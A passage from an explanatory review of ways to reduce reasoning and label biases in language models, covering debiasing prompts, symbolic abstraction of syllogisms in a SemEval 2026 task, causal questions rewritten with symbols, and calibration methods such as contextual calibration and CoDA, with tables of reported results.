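| GPT-3.5 | Step-by-step debiasing | 98% | 71% | 27% |

With debiasing, the models chose "unknown" even on clear questions, where the text gave the answer, so their results on ambiguous questions alone make debiasing look more effective than it was. When Yang and colleagues removed the "unknown" option, Mistral's accuracy on clear questions was still lower with the debiasing phrase (66%) than without it (88%), so wrong "unknown" answers weren't the only problem.

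The usual measure of bias on this test hides the problem. For clear questions, it is:

bias score = 2 × (stereotyped answers ÷ all answers except "unknown") − 1

Suppose a model gives 55 stereotyped answers and 45 others to 100 clear questions, for a bias score of 10%. If a warning makes it answer "unknown" 80 times and split the other 20 answers evenly, its score drops to 0%, which counts as perfect. Mistral's actual score improved from 4.7% to 3.1%, while its accuracy on clear questions fell from 77% to 17%.

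These models are old, but *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports the same trade-off in Llama 3.1 and 3.2. Similarly, in logic problems, a model warned about believable conclusions could call more arguments invalid, which would reduce one kind of error without improving its reasoning.

### Cases where the bias points to the right answer

Every test of a debiasing prompt needs cases in which the suspected bias leads to the correct answer. Otherwise, a model that has learned to oppose the bias looks the same as one that has learned to ignore it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, included this control. They gave models questions with two options, sometimes adding a claim that most people chose one of them:

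| Model | Prompt | No claim | Claim favours right answer | Claim favours wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Ordinary | 84.3% | 81.4% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Debiasing | 82.4% | 83.6% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | Ordinary | 77.0% | 83.8% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | Debiasing | 75.4% | 73.4% | 64.9% |

The debiasing prompt narrowed the gap between the last two columns by about five points in both models. For the smaller model, this was a real improvement with little downside. The larger model became less biased only because it made more mistakes, whichever answer the claim favoured.

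The prompt cut the larger model's accuracy from 66.2% to 40.9% on a separate set of questions without any claim. Wang and colleagues suggest that it made the model reject helpful and harmful signals alike. But these questions contained no such signals, and guessing would have scored 50%, so the prompt may have disrupted the answers in some other way.

The same paper shows that a one-sided test can be misleading. After the researchers trained the larger model only on claims that favoured wrong answers, it kept its original choice more often when a claim favoured the wrong answer (84.2% of the time, up from 63.6%), but less often when a claim favoured the right answer (71.2%, down from 90.4%).

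Controls are usually easy to build for biases that come from the problem itself. A test for fame bias should include pairs in which the more famous river is also the longer one, and a test with altered riddles should include the originals. Warning a model that riddles may be altered could help it with the cowboy who leaves on Monday, but the model should still be able to explain the original, in which he leaves on Sunday.

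## Rewriting the problem so that familiar content cannot decide it

Many questions would have the same answer if they were about something else, so a prompt can replace the familiar content that triggers a bias. For example, the validity of a syllogism about roses doesn't depend on roses. Replacing the word with a letter leaves the answer unchanged and removes the believable conclusion that might have swayed the model. This method doesn't work when the question is about the triggering content itself.

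### From roses to letters

Consider this argument: all roses are flowers, some flowers fade quickly, so some roses fade quickly. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. Three steps rewrite the argument, and a fourth decides whether it is valid:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Extract the terms | Roses, flowers, things that fade quickly |
| Assign symbols | A, B, C |
| Normalise the sentences | All A are B. Some B are C. So some A are C. |
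| Decide | Invalid |

Normalising means putting each sentence into one of four standard forms: "all A are B", "no A are B", "some A are B" or "some A are not B".

A person can check the verdict by finding other words that make the premises true and the conclusion false. For example, all dogs are animals and some animals are cats, but no dogs are cats. A program can look the answer up, because the number of possible arguments is small. Each of the three sentences has one of four forms, and the term the premises share (here B) can come first or second in each premise, which allows four arrangements. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible arguments. Traditional logic counts 24 of them as valid, and the rose argument isn't among them.

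Using a lookup table to check validity keeps a conclusion's believability from affecting the verdict, but the model can still make mistakes when translating the argument into letters. If it misread the first premise as "all flowers are roses", the argument would become "all B are A, some B are C, so some A are C", which is valid.

Language models make mistakes like this. In an example from *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026), the model's first step was to extract terms from the premise that all penguins "belong to the class of birds". It extracted "class of birds", which the program could not connect with "birds" in the conclusion. In a French example from *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026), "dog" and "canine" were both translated as "chien", so the premise that all dogs are canines became "all dogs are dogs".

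At the second step, a model may use two symbols where it needs one. In *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026) describe a model that turned "not composed of computers" into a new property, "noncomputer", which had no logical connection to "computer". Normalising is hard when the wording is convoluted. "There are no humans that are not made of glass" means that all humans are made of glass, but Akinfaderin and Diallo's model recorded it as "no humans are made of glass". Some sentences are ambiguous even to people. "It is not true that any flower is a plant" could mean that no flower is a plant or that not every flower is.

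Even the last step depends on a convention. Traditional logic takes "all A are B" to imply that at least one A exists, but modern theorem provers don't. A system that uses a prover has to add this assumption itself, or it will reject some arguments that traditional logic accepts.

### A competition about content effects

These three teams were competing in Task 11 of SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing. The organisers published 960 English syllogisms for training, split almost equally among the four combinations of valid or invalid and plausible or implausible. Entrants had to predict whether each syllogism was valid, regardless of its plausibility. In one plausible but invalid example, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion is that every canine is a mammal.

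The first of four subtasks used arguments like this one, with a test set of 191. The second added irrelevant premises, and systems also had to pick out the relevant ones. The third and fourth repeated the first two in twelve languages, including German and Telugu.

SemEval measured bias by comparing accuracy on the four groups of arguments:

validity gap = average difference in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments of the same plausibility

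plausibility gap = average difference in accuracy between plausible and implausible arguments of the same validity

total content effect = (validity gap + plausibility gap) ÷ 2

Both gaps are absolute differences, but only the plausibility gap measures what Bertolazzi and colleagues called a content effect. A program that labeled every argument valid would have a validity gap of 100 and a plausibility gap of 0, so its total content effect would be 50 even though its answers never depended on content.

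The ranking combined this number with accuracy:

score = accuracy ÷ (1 + ln(1 + total content effect))

The penalty rises fastest when the content effect is near zero. Two teams each got one test argument wrong, which gave them 99.5% accuracy, a total content effect of 1.06 and a score of only 57.7. Another team had 97.9% accuracy, equivalent to four mistakes, but scored 95.8. Its mistakes were evidently spread evenly across the four groups, so their effects almost cancelled out.

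Kartáč and colleagues also show that a system with no bias at all would usually have a total content effect above zero, because chance alone makes its accuracy differ a little between groups. They derive an approximate average for such a system:

expected total content effect ≈ 200 × √(a(1 − a) ÷ πN)

Here a is accuracy as a fraction and N is the number of arguments in each group. With 98% accuracy and 48 arguments per group, the formula gives 2.3, which is enough to cut the score by more than half. Only four entries for the first subtask had a content effect significantly above chance when compared with simulated unbiased systems.

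### Giving the symbols to a program

At least nine of the 35 teams in the first subtask got every answer right. The table shows some of the results:

| System | What decides validity | Accuracy | Total content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash with a prompt only | The model | 98.4% | 2.13 |
| Muhamad and colleagues | Lookup table | 100% | 0 |
| Fu and colleagues | Lookup table | 100% | 0 |
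| Kartáč and colleagues | Theorem prover | 95.3% | 3.21 |
| Li and colleagues | Fine-tuned language model | 96.3% | 2.15 |
| Shaikh and colleagues | Fine-tuned small classifier | 100% | 0 |

Muhamad and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each argument in the standard forms, then used ordinary code to identify its form and look it up. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, combined fixed text patterns with a language model to rewrite the arguments. Both systems add steps around the model without changing its weights.

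The last two rows show results from changing a model's weights. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on syllogisms in which placeholders replaced real things. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained a much smaller text classifier on artificial syllogisms covering all 256 forms. This classifier also got perfect scores on the second and third subtasks, but only 89% accuracy on the fourth. Fine-tuning therefore only matched the lookup tables on plain English syllogisms, and the classifier can only judge syllogisms.

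The Gemini result leaves little for abstraction to fix. By the formula above, an unbiased system with 98.4% accuracy would average a total content effect of about 2.0, almost exactly what Gemini had. Muhamad and colleagues attribute some of its errors to plausibility, but their main example is doubtful. The premises were that no bikes are cars and that every bike is a vehicle, and Gemini accepted the conclusion that some vehicles are bikes. If at least one bike exists, as the competition assumed, the second premise is enough to prove this, so Gemini may have lost a point for a correct inference. Kartáč and colleagues discuss an argument of the same form about birds, fish and animals, which they call logically valid, though not a proper syllogism because birds appear in all three sentences.

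Weaker models have more to gain. Kartáč and colleagues used the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to translate each sentence into a logical formula and gave the formulas to Prover9, a theorem prover. They then changed parts of the system and tested each version on 500 of the training arguments:

| Who writes the formulas | Who decides | Accuracy | Total content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Qwen3 4B, from the original text | 84.2% | 14.67 |
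| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 4B | 79.2% | 20.21 |
| Qwen3 4B, in Prover9's own notation | Prover9 | 86.0% | 12.23 |
| Qwen3 4B, in LaTeX | Prover9 | 95.8% | 2.28 |

The second and fourth rows are the most useful comparison. The model could write good formulas, and the prover judged them almost perfectly, but the model judged them less accurately than it judged the original sentences. The second row doesn't test pure symbols, because the researchers asked for predicates named with ordinary words, such as computer(x). The familiar content was still visible to the model, and logical notation alone evidently didn't stop the model from using it.

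In the last two rows, training imbalance affects the remedy itself. Kartáč and colleagues chose LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, because it is common in training data. When the model wrote directly in Prover9's rarer notation, 18% of its formulas contained syntax errors, many of them fragments of LaTeX. The researchers avoided this problem by having the model write in LaTeX and converting the result with simple code.

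Other design choices mattered less. The model translated each sentence separately so that it couldn't see the whole argument, but translating everything at once gave the same accuracy. Of the 21 remaining errors on the training arguments, 10 came from wrong labels in the data, and only 2 were clear mistakes in translation.

A prover also works well for finding the relevant premises. Kartáč and colleagues' program removes one premise at a time and counts it as necessary if the proof then fails. On a 0-to-100 scale that accounts for both missed and wrongly chosen premises, this method scored 87.8, compared with 72.7 when the language model chose the premises from the formulas.

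### When the translation is poor

A logic program can't correct errors made in translating an argument into logical form. Akinfaderin and Diallo used Llama 4 Maverick to extract the structure of each argument and Z3, another logic program, to judge it. Their results, unlike those in the table above, come from the training data, which they split into separate portions for choosing the models and for evaluation. On its own, the combination of Llama and Z3 got 74.7% right, compared with 93.4% for a vote among five differently prompted models.

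It correctly judged 97.6% of invalid arguments but only 52.2% of valid ones. Akinfaderin and Diallo explain that a mistranslation usually breaks the chain of reasoning in a valid argument, but rarely creates one in an invalid argument. A likely reason is that only 24 of the 256 forms are valid, so a mistranslation that turned an argument into a random form would make it valid only about 9% of the time.

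Belief had hardly any influence on Z3 alone, even though its total content effect of 26.3 looks like severe bias. Calculated from its average accuracy on each group, the plausibility gap was about 2 points and the validity gap about 45. It was also slightly more accurate on valid arguments with implausible conclusions than on those with plausible ones. Its errors therefore came mostly from awkward wording.

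The team therefore used Z3 only when the five models split three to two, which happened for 76 of the 960 arguments. Z3's answer replaced the majority's 30 times and was correct in 19 of those cases, a net gain of eight correct answers. Accuracy rose to 94.3% and the total content effect fell from 3.39 to 2.85. Both changes are small compared with the variation between the five rounds of testing, so they are only weak evidence that the combination is better than the vote alone.

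### Asking the model to do everything

A prompt can also ask the model to perform all four steps by itself. Li and colleagues report negative results for ordinary prompting, a structured chain of thought, and self-consistency, which takes the most common answer from several attempts. None worked as well as fine-tuning. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners* (2024) similarly reports that worked examples in the prompt helped models with valid syllogisms but didn't eliminate the content effect, and made contradictory conclusions more common. Fine-tuning brought medium-sized models close to perfect.

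More detailed instructions may not even be better than short ones. Akinfaderin and Diallo tried four prompts on Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3 32B, using 200 arguments. These are the averages for the three models:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Total content effect |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 82.5% | 8.7 |
| Rules and seven worked examples | 85.5% | 7.4 |
| Rules and examples with written reasoning | 88.7% | 8.8 |
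| Request to identify the logical structure first | 85.7% | 5.2 |

The third prompt told the models to ignore real-world facts and included an argument that was invalid "despite the believable surface". It gave the best accuracy but not the lowest content effect. By Kartáč and colleagues' formula, unbiased models with these accuracies would have an average content effect between 5 and 6, so the short request in the last row left no measurable bias. The sample is too small to show that this request is better than the other prompts.

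A less strict kind of abstraction keeps some of the original language. *Improving Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Quasi-Symbolic Abstractions* (Ranaldi, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such method, QuaSAR. A single prompt tells the model to identify the relevant quantities and relations, restate the problem in a mixture of symbols and words, reason through it in that form, and give an answer. The method uses no outside solver, and the model can leave parts of the problem in words where symbols wouldn't help.

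The researchers compared QuaSAR with an ordinary chain of thought on seven tests of mathematics, science and reading. QuaSAR raised GPT-4o's accuracy on all seven, by an average of 3.8 points in the results table, although the paper's introduction gives the average as 8%. Llama 3 70B gained 6.0 points and Qwen2 72B gained 4.1. Smaller models mostly didn't benefit. Llama 3 8B lost 0.8 points on average, and Qwen2 7B did worse on six of the seven tests. Ranaldi and colleagues conclude that only larger models can follow such a complex procedure from a prompt alone. The smaller models did improve when the researchers fine-tuned them on solutions written in this style.

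These seven tests don't set familiar content against logic, so the gains don't show that QuaSAR reduces a reasoning bias. The more recent *Thinking in Schemas* (Ranaldi, Ranaldi and colleagues, 2026) does measure the content effect. Its method, Boethius, has the model work out the form of an argument from the premises before applying it to the actual terms. The paper reports higher accuracy and a substantially lower content effect, which large models achieved with a prompt alone. Li and colleagues' negative results may therefore reflect the limits of particular prompts or of a small model rather than of prompting in general.

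### Using familiar facts on purpose

The opposite strategy makes the content more familiar to counteract attestation bias, in which a model accepts an inference because its training data presents the conclusion as true. *If lions are fed on hay, then lions eat hay* is a valid inference, but a model may reject it because its training data indicates that lions don't eat hay.

*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* takes advantage of the fact that this bias does less damage when the premise is true. If a premise is true and the conclusion follows from it, the conclusion must also be true, so a model that relies on memory will still give the right answer. The method has four steps:

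1. The model identifies the kinds of thing involved, here an animal and a food.
2. It writes about ten new premises of the same kind that it takes to be true, such as "horses are fed on oats".
3. It judges each new inference, such as whether horses eat oats if they are fed on oats.
4. A program averages the probabilities that the model gives to "true".

Stating what kind of thing each term refers to keeps the verb's meaning from changing. For example, "kills" implies "cures" when a medicine kills a disease, but not when a person kills an animal.

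The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B on 1,784 inferences. They also tried replacing the names with general labels such as "person" or "location", which is a simple form of abstraction. In this table, 0 means no better than accepting every inference, and 100 is perfect:

| Method | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Original names | 23.9 | 36.7 |
| General labels | 25.9 | 35.1 |
| One new example | 31.2 | 41.9 |
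| All new examples | 35.5 | 50.9 |

Even one familiar example helped, but general labels hardly did. The gain came mostly on inferences where memory had favored the wrong answer, with scores rising from 0 to 10.0 for GPT-3.5 and from 0 to 23.8 for Llama 3. Where memory had favored the right answer, scores fell from 82.0 to 56.1 for GPT-3.5 and from 81.1 to 69.6 for Llama 3. The method made the models less dependent on memory but did not make them good at inference.

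Checking a conclusion against examples also can't show whether it follows from the premises or just happens to be true in every example. If asked whether a country's capital must be its largest city, a model might check Paris, London and Tokyo, which are all the largest cities in their countries, and answer yes, even though Canberra is an exception. More examples help only if they include the exceptions, which a model that tends to use famous examples may miss.

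The researchers found that, as a related side effect, the method made the models worse at inferences where relative word frequency favoured the wrong answer. GPT-3.5's score fell from 29.4 to 20.8 and Llama 3's from 47.9 to 42.3. They suggest that the popular names in the new examples strengthened the frequency bias. The method also takes a lot of computation, since writing the new premises for Llama 3 took about 100 hours of processor time.

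### Causal questions without familiar names

Replacing names with symbols can also test how much a model depends on the names. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) does this with CLadder, a set of yes-or-no questions that give some probabilities and ask about cause and effect. A question about whether smoking causes cancer becomes one about whether X1 causes X2, with the same numbers and correct answer. A model that reasons only from the numbers should do equally well on both versions.

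CLadder has three levels of question. An observational question asks what tends to go together, such as how common cancer is among smokers. An interventional question asks what would happen if someone changed something, such as making people smoke. A counterfactual question asks what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Yu and Zhou used 500 questions from each level and five models with between 3.8 and 14 billion parameters. The table shows average accuracy:

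| Level | Familiar names | Symbols | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | 50.8% | 51.2% | −0.4 points |
| Interventional | 61.8% | 54.2% | 7.6 points |
| Counterfactual | 56.0% | 53.4% | 2.7 points |

All five models did worse on interventional questions without the names. Scores fell more on topics about which people have strong causal beliefs, such as vaccines (21.3 points) and smoking (12.1 points), but rose on questions about water. Scores for nine larger models still fell by an average of 6.7 points.

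Yu and Zhou argue that symbols didn't simply make the questions harder, because accuracy on observational questions hardly changed. But guessing gives 50% on a yes-or-no question, and the models were already at that level with the original names, so their accuracy had almost no room to fall.

The same objection applies to the paper's main control, which used CLadder questions with invented words as names. Replacing those words with symbols changed accuracy on interventional questions by less than 0.1 points on average. Yu and Zhou take this as evidence that familiar names caused the 7.6-point fall. But one of the five models answered "no" to every question with invented words, another answered "yes" to 92% of them, and the other three scored near chance. The control shows that these models could barely answer such questions without familiar names, but it doesn't show whether they were relying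 on remembered facts or just had trouble keeping track of unfamiliar labels.

Some of the rewritten questions were also faulty. One gives figures for people who "drink coffee" and people who don't, but asks whether "X2 coffee" makes an alarm more likely to ring, because the program had replaced "drinking" but not "drink". Another gives the probability of X3 (freckles) but asks about X2, which had replaced "treatment". Yu and Zhou acknowledge some ungrammatical wording and argue that it can't explain the overall pattern. Both examples are among the three they selected for the largest loss of confidence, so the examples don't show how common such faults were.

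### Replacing too much

Scores fell much more on two other tests, CRASS and e-CARE, which ask about everyday causes and consequences. The nine larger models dropped from 91.6% to 62.0% on CRASS and from 81.1% to 63.0% on e-CARE. But unlike CLadder's questions, these don't state the probabilities or causal links, so Yu and Zhou replaced every noun.

Replacing nouns with symbols deletes the facts that the answer depends on, so a correct reasoner would do worse too. For example, most people can say what would have happened if a glass had fallen on a pillow instead of a stone floor, but nobody could answer if the question named only X1, X2 and X3. On e-CARE, the share of correct answers that became wrong rose from 21% when the program replaced at most two nouns to 37% when it replaced eight or more. Yu and Zhou interpret this as dependence on familiar words, but missing information would produce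 the same pattern.

The models also had no room to reason before answering. For CLadder, the researchers compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token of the answer, and for the other two tests they compared the probabilities of the options. The drops were smaller for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering: 3.2 points on CLadder, 15.7 on CRASS and 15.1 on e-CARE. About 20% of its answers were unusable, so the exact figures are uncertain.

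### Prompts that narrowed the gap

Yu and Zhou then tested whether prompts could help the five smaller models with interventional questions. One prompt, CausalCoT, asks the model to identify the causal structure, the type of question and any necessary adjustment before answering. A stricter single prompt, which they call a scaffold, makes the model list each causal link and write out the intervention in a fixed format.

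| Prompt | Familiar names | Symbols | Gap | Unusable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 62.6% | 55.6% | 7.0 points | 0% |
| CausalCoT | 30.9% | 25.8% | 5.1 points | 48.1% |
| Scaffold | 57.2% | 53.4% | 3.8 points | 3.4% |

The scaffold nearly halved the gap, but only because accuracy fell more on the original questions than on the rewritten ones. Three models lost 10 to 13 points on the originals, while the other two, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, improved on both versions. The gap alone is a misleading measure of success because a prompt that made a model guess every time would reduce it to zero.

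CausalCoT's low accuracy is mostly due to answers that the researchers' program couldn't read. The researchers limited responses to 256 tokens with this prompt, so some of the models may have reached the limit before answering. The result is weak evidence of how well CausalCoT would work with enough tokens.

Adding five solved examples reduced the gap to 1.4 points. Here too, three of the smaller models did worse on the original questions, by 6 to 11 points. But Qwen2.5 14B reached 72.2% on the questions with symbols, above the 64.0% it got on the originals when asked directly. So at least one model could handle the symbols much better than its direct answers suggested.

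This helps to explain why abstraction gave some SemEval teams perfect results but lowered accuracy in *Caliper*. The teams gave the symbols to a table or prover that handles them without error, while Yu and Zhou gave them to models that had to answer immediately. QuaSAR is between the two, because the model handles the symbols itself but can write out its steps. Only large models benefited from it consistently. The studies used different problems, so they are only loosely comparable. The best direct evidence is Kartáč and colleagues' experiment, in which a prover judged a small model's formulas far better than the model did.

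### When content is evidence

Replacing familiar terms with symbols is safe only if the answer depends only on the structure that the symbols preserve. Syllogisms meet this condition by definition, but many other questions don't. Whether the Nile is longer than the Lena can't be answered once the rivers become A and B. A doctor who hears that a patient became ill after taking a drug should consider the drug's known effects, and in everyday reasoning about causes, prior knowledge is often the best evidence available.

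Even when the structure of a problem is enough to solve it, a biased model can choose the wrong structure. A program removes the bias from the calculation, but the model can still translate the problem into the wrong equation. For the coat that costs £80 after a 20% discount, the correct equation is 0.8 × original price = 80, which gives £100. A model that is used to finding sale prices may instead write 0.8 × 80, which gives £64.

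The cowboy riddle shows how hard it can be to decide which words matter. Replacing the day names with numbers and removing the cowboy and his horse turns the altered version into a plain problem in which someone arrives on day 1, stays one night and leaves on day 2. The same rewriting makes the original impossible, because the person stays one night but arrives and leaves on day 1. The original's solution depends on "Sunday" also being a possible name for a horse, and replacing the word with a number removes that possibility.

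## Measuring a model's default answer and correcting for it

Calibration corrects the model's probabilities rather than rewriting the problem. It first measures what the model answers when the informative part of the question is blank, then discounts that default when the model answers the real question.

### Dividing by the answer to a blank

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, introduced this idea as contextual calibration. They gave GPT-3 two labelled film reviews, one negative and one positive, followed by "N/A" in place of a third. "N/A" expresses no opinion, so an unbiased model would call it positive with a probability of 50%. GPT-3's figure was 61.8%. The correction is a division:

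calibrated score = P(answer | real input) ÷ P(answer | blank input)

The instructions and examples stay the same in both prompts, and the answer with the highest score wins. Suppose that a model leans more heavily toward "positive":

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Blank input | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Real input | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Real ÷ blank | 0.86 | 1.33 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

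After the correction, the answer flips to negative. The model still gave "positive" a higher probability than "negative", but the preference was weaker than for a review with no content, so the words of the review must have made "positive" less likely. In terms of Bayes' rule, dividing by each label's prior probability leaves only how well the review fits that label.

GPT-3's default answer seems to come partly from imbalanced training data. On a test with 14 equally common topics, it chose the label "book" 11 times as often as "artist". It tended to choose topics more often when their names were more common in Google's digitised books (a correlation of 0.67). Without examples in the prompt, calibration raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy on this test from 22.0% to 59.7%. Calibration had little room to help where the model was already accurate. With eight examples, its accuracy on film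 reviews went from 95.6% to 95.3%.

### Scoring an answer against a question-free baseline

When the possible answers are phrases, a correct one can lose just because its wording is rare. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of a man who wants to submerge himself in water and can choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. Only the bath makes sense, but few people write "whirlpool bath". They therefore divide by the probability of the phrase without the question:

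score = P(answer | question) ÷ P(answer | "? the answer is:")

The denominator keeps the end of the prompt so that the model still predicts an answer rather than some other kind of text. This score raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on a set of common-sense questions and from 33.2% to 58.0% on a set of science questions.

### Finding a neutral blank

"N/A" is not always a neutral input. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) points out that an inference problem has two texts, and if both are "N/A", the model may judge that one follows from the other. That default comes from the blank input and has nothing to do with real inputs. The paper instead averages the model's probabilities over a batch of real inputs and uses that average as the default. This requires no extra calls to the model, but the average mixes the model's bias with the true share of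 each answer. If 90 of 100 reviews really are positive, even a perfect model will have a high average for "positive", and the correction will push it toward "negative".

With two possible answers, all these methods amount to moving a threshold. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) writes the shared rule like this:

answer "positive" if log odds of "positive" for this input > c

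The methods differ only in whether they measure the model's default answer, c, from "N/A", random words, a prompt without the question, or a batch of real inputs. Moving the threshold can balance the answers across labels without making them correct. In one paper, using the batch average restored balance in all 298 setups where a model had defaulted to one label, but restored accuracy in only 207.

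A test on more recent models was less encouraging. *TriCalRAG* (2026) had Qwen2.5 14B and Mistral Small 22B judge whether extracts from computer logs showed a fault, and half of the extracts did. It counted a setup as lopsided if the model reported faults in more than 85% or fewer than 15% of extracts. Of 24 setups, 11 were lopsided without correction, 10 with contextual calibration and 12 with batch calibration. Contextual calibration also made two setups lopsided that were not lopsided before, so the default it measured sometimes put the threshold in the wrong place.

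### CoDA: masking one word at a time

Contextual calibration blanks out the whole input. Zhang and colleagues designed CoDA, short for "contrastive decoding to amplify overshadowed knowledge", to find the particular words that a model neglects. In one of their examples, a model names Yoshua Bengio, who works in Canada, when the prompt asks for a famous African researcher in machine learning. CoDA works as follows:

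1. The model predicts the next token from the full prompt, then again with one word masked, such as "African".
2. For each prediction, CoDA keeps only plausible tokens, meaning those at least 1% as probable as the most probable one.
3. It compares the two predictions to decide whether the model is neglecting the masked word. Tokens that fit the masked prompt better lower the total, and tokens that are plausible only with the full prompt raise it. A positive total marks the word as neglected. If the total is not positive, CoDA tries masking another word.
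4. Once it has found a neglected word, it scores the candidate tokens by the difference between the two predictions and outputs the best one.

For a token that is plausible in both cases, the score is:

score = log P(token | full prompt) − log P(token | masked prompt)

Suppose a model assigns Bengio a probability of 0.50 and an African researcher 0.10 with the full prompt, and 0.60 and 0.02 with the masked prompt. Using natural logarithms, Bengio scores −0.18 and the African researcher 1.61. The African researcher now ranks first, even though the full prompt made Bengio five times as likely.

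The subtraction can only amplify a difference that already exists. If "African" had no effect on a model's output, both predictions would be identical and every token would score zero. This fits Zhang and colleagues' observation that the rare pattern is harder to recover with CoDA as overshadowing gets stronger.

They tested it on three datasets. MemoTrap includes requests to end a familiar proverb with an unfamiliar word. NQ-Swap replaces the correct name in a passage with another and expects the model to answer with the new name. Overshadow is their own collection. The table shows the percentage of exactly matching answers:

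| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B with CoDA | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B with CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoTrap, proverbs | 28.8 | 41.9 | 31.3 | 42.5 |
| NQ-Swap | 8.5 | 26.8 | 12.6 | 27.7 |
| Overshadow, questions about time | 41.4 | 65.0 | 39.5 | 61.2 |
| Overshadow, synthetic data | 20.8 | 46.8 | 21.6 | 49.5 |

The paper's headline gains of 13.1% on MemoTrap, 18.3% on NQ-Swap and 27.9% on Overshadow are in percentage points, and each is the best result for that dataset. Gains on the other three MemoTrap tasks were between 5.5 and 9.2 points. CoDA beat chain-of-thought prompting on every task where the researchers tried both methods. However, the two models tested are old and still got most of the NQ-Swap answers wrong.

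### When a model hides its probabilities

All these methods need token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. CoDA also has to intervene in the choice of each token, so a user who receives only finished text can't apply it.

For contextual calibration, there is an approximation. A user can send the blank prompt many times and count the answers, so that 70 "positives" in 100 runs give a default of about 0.7. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that repeated sampling can estimate such defaults, but that a separate estimate for every question can be prohibitively expensive. The error of the estimate shrinks slowly with the number of runs, n:

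standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For an answer with a default probability of 0.7, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.05 with 100 runs and 0.10 with 20. Rare answers are a bigger problem because the method divides by each answer's estimated default probability. An answer with a default probability of 1% has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 runs, which would make its estimate zero and the division impossible. Adding one to every count avoids this, but the rarest answers' scores then depend heavily on the arbitrary choice of how much to add.

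Researchers use repeated answers to see what a model knows or prefers. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, ask a model six times for facts relevant to a question and count how often each one appears, assuming that a model states what it knows every time and what it guesses only sometimes. *TriCalRAG* counted Claude Haiku 4.5's answers through its commercial interface. Without examples, the model reported faults in 92% of the extracts from one log collection and 11% from another, although the true share was 50% in both. A default measured on one kind of input may therefore be wrong for another. Neither study divided by its counts to correct the model's answers, so they support sampling as a way to measure a default but don't test the full correction.

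### Examples as a second imbalance

Many prompts include a few solved examples, and these can be imbalanced too. Zhao and colleagues found that a small version of GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent among the examples or came near the end. After three positive reviews followed by one negative, it labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative, so a label's position could matter more than its frequency. With one pair of examples, reversing the order changed accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.

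The effect is still large in some newer models. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models of up to 8 billion parameters eight descriptions of animals, all labelled "cat", then tested them on descriptions of dogs. Accuracy was at most 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples were balanced. The largest model, Qwen3 8B, got 42% right when seven of the eight examples were cats, but 0% when all eight were.

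Contextual calibration only partly corrected this. In a 1-billion-parameter model, it raised accuracy from 0% to 60% on the animals and from 0% to 100% on an arithmetic task, but left it at 0% on a task about negation. Changing the examples worked better. Putting a single dog example last raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while putting it first made no difference. Liu's main tests used models that had not been instruction-tuned. In an instruction-tuned Llama model with its normal chat format, the gap between balanced and one-sided examples was only 18 points.

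Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, tested five small instruction-tuned models on textual inference. When the prompt contained a single example, the example's label significantly affected four of the models on at least one dataset, but not Mistral 7B. The researchers also measured what share of a model's answers would have to change for its label totals to match the true ones. For Llama 3.1 8B on one dataset, this share was 14.1% without an example, 29.6% after a "neutral" example and 0.7% after an "entailment" example. A single example can evidently cancel a model's default bias if its label favours the opposite answer, but a user would need labelled test cases to know which example to choose.

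*BiasICL* (2025) reports the same tendency in models judging medical images, which gave a diagnosis more often when more of the examples in the prompt had it. Balancing labels is still a standard precaution, and *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) balances them so that label frequency cannot explain its results.

The relevance of a prompt's examples may matter more than their balance. In *TriCalRAG*, 6 of 8 setups were lopsided before any correction when the prompt had two fixed examples, but none were when it had the three labelled cases most similar to each new extract. Some of that improvement may come from the model copying the examples' labels, since similar extracts often have the same label.

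### Repeating one solution method

Examples can also repeat a long solution method, which might produce an Einstellung effect when a shortcut becomes available. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* tests this with sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, where the solver can ignore the 7s and just add 5 and 9. In the longer problems, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, no number appears on both sides. The models answered the six shortcut problems either on their own or after the six long ones. With a chain of thought, the results were:

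| Model | Correct, shortcut problems alone | Correct, after long problems | Steps in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
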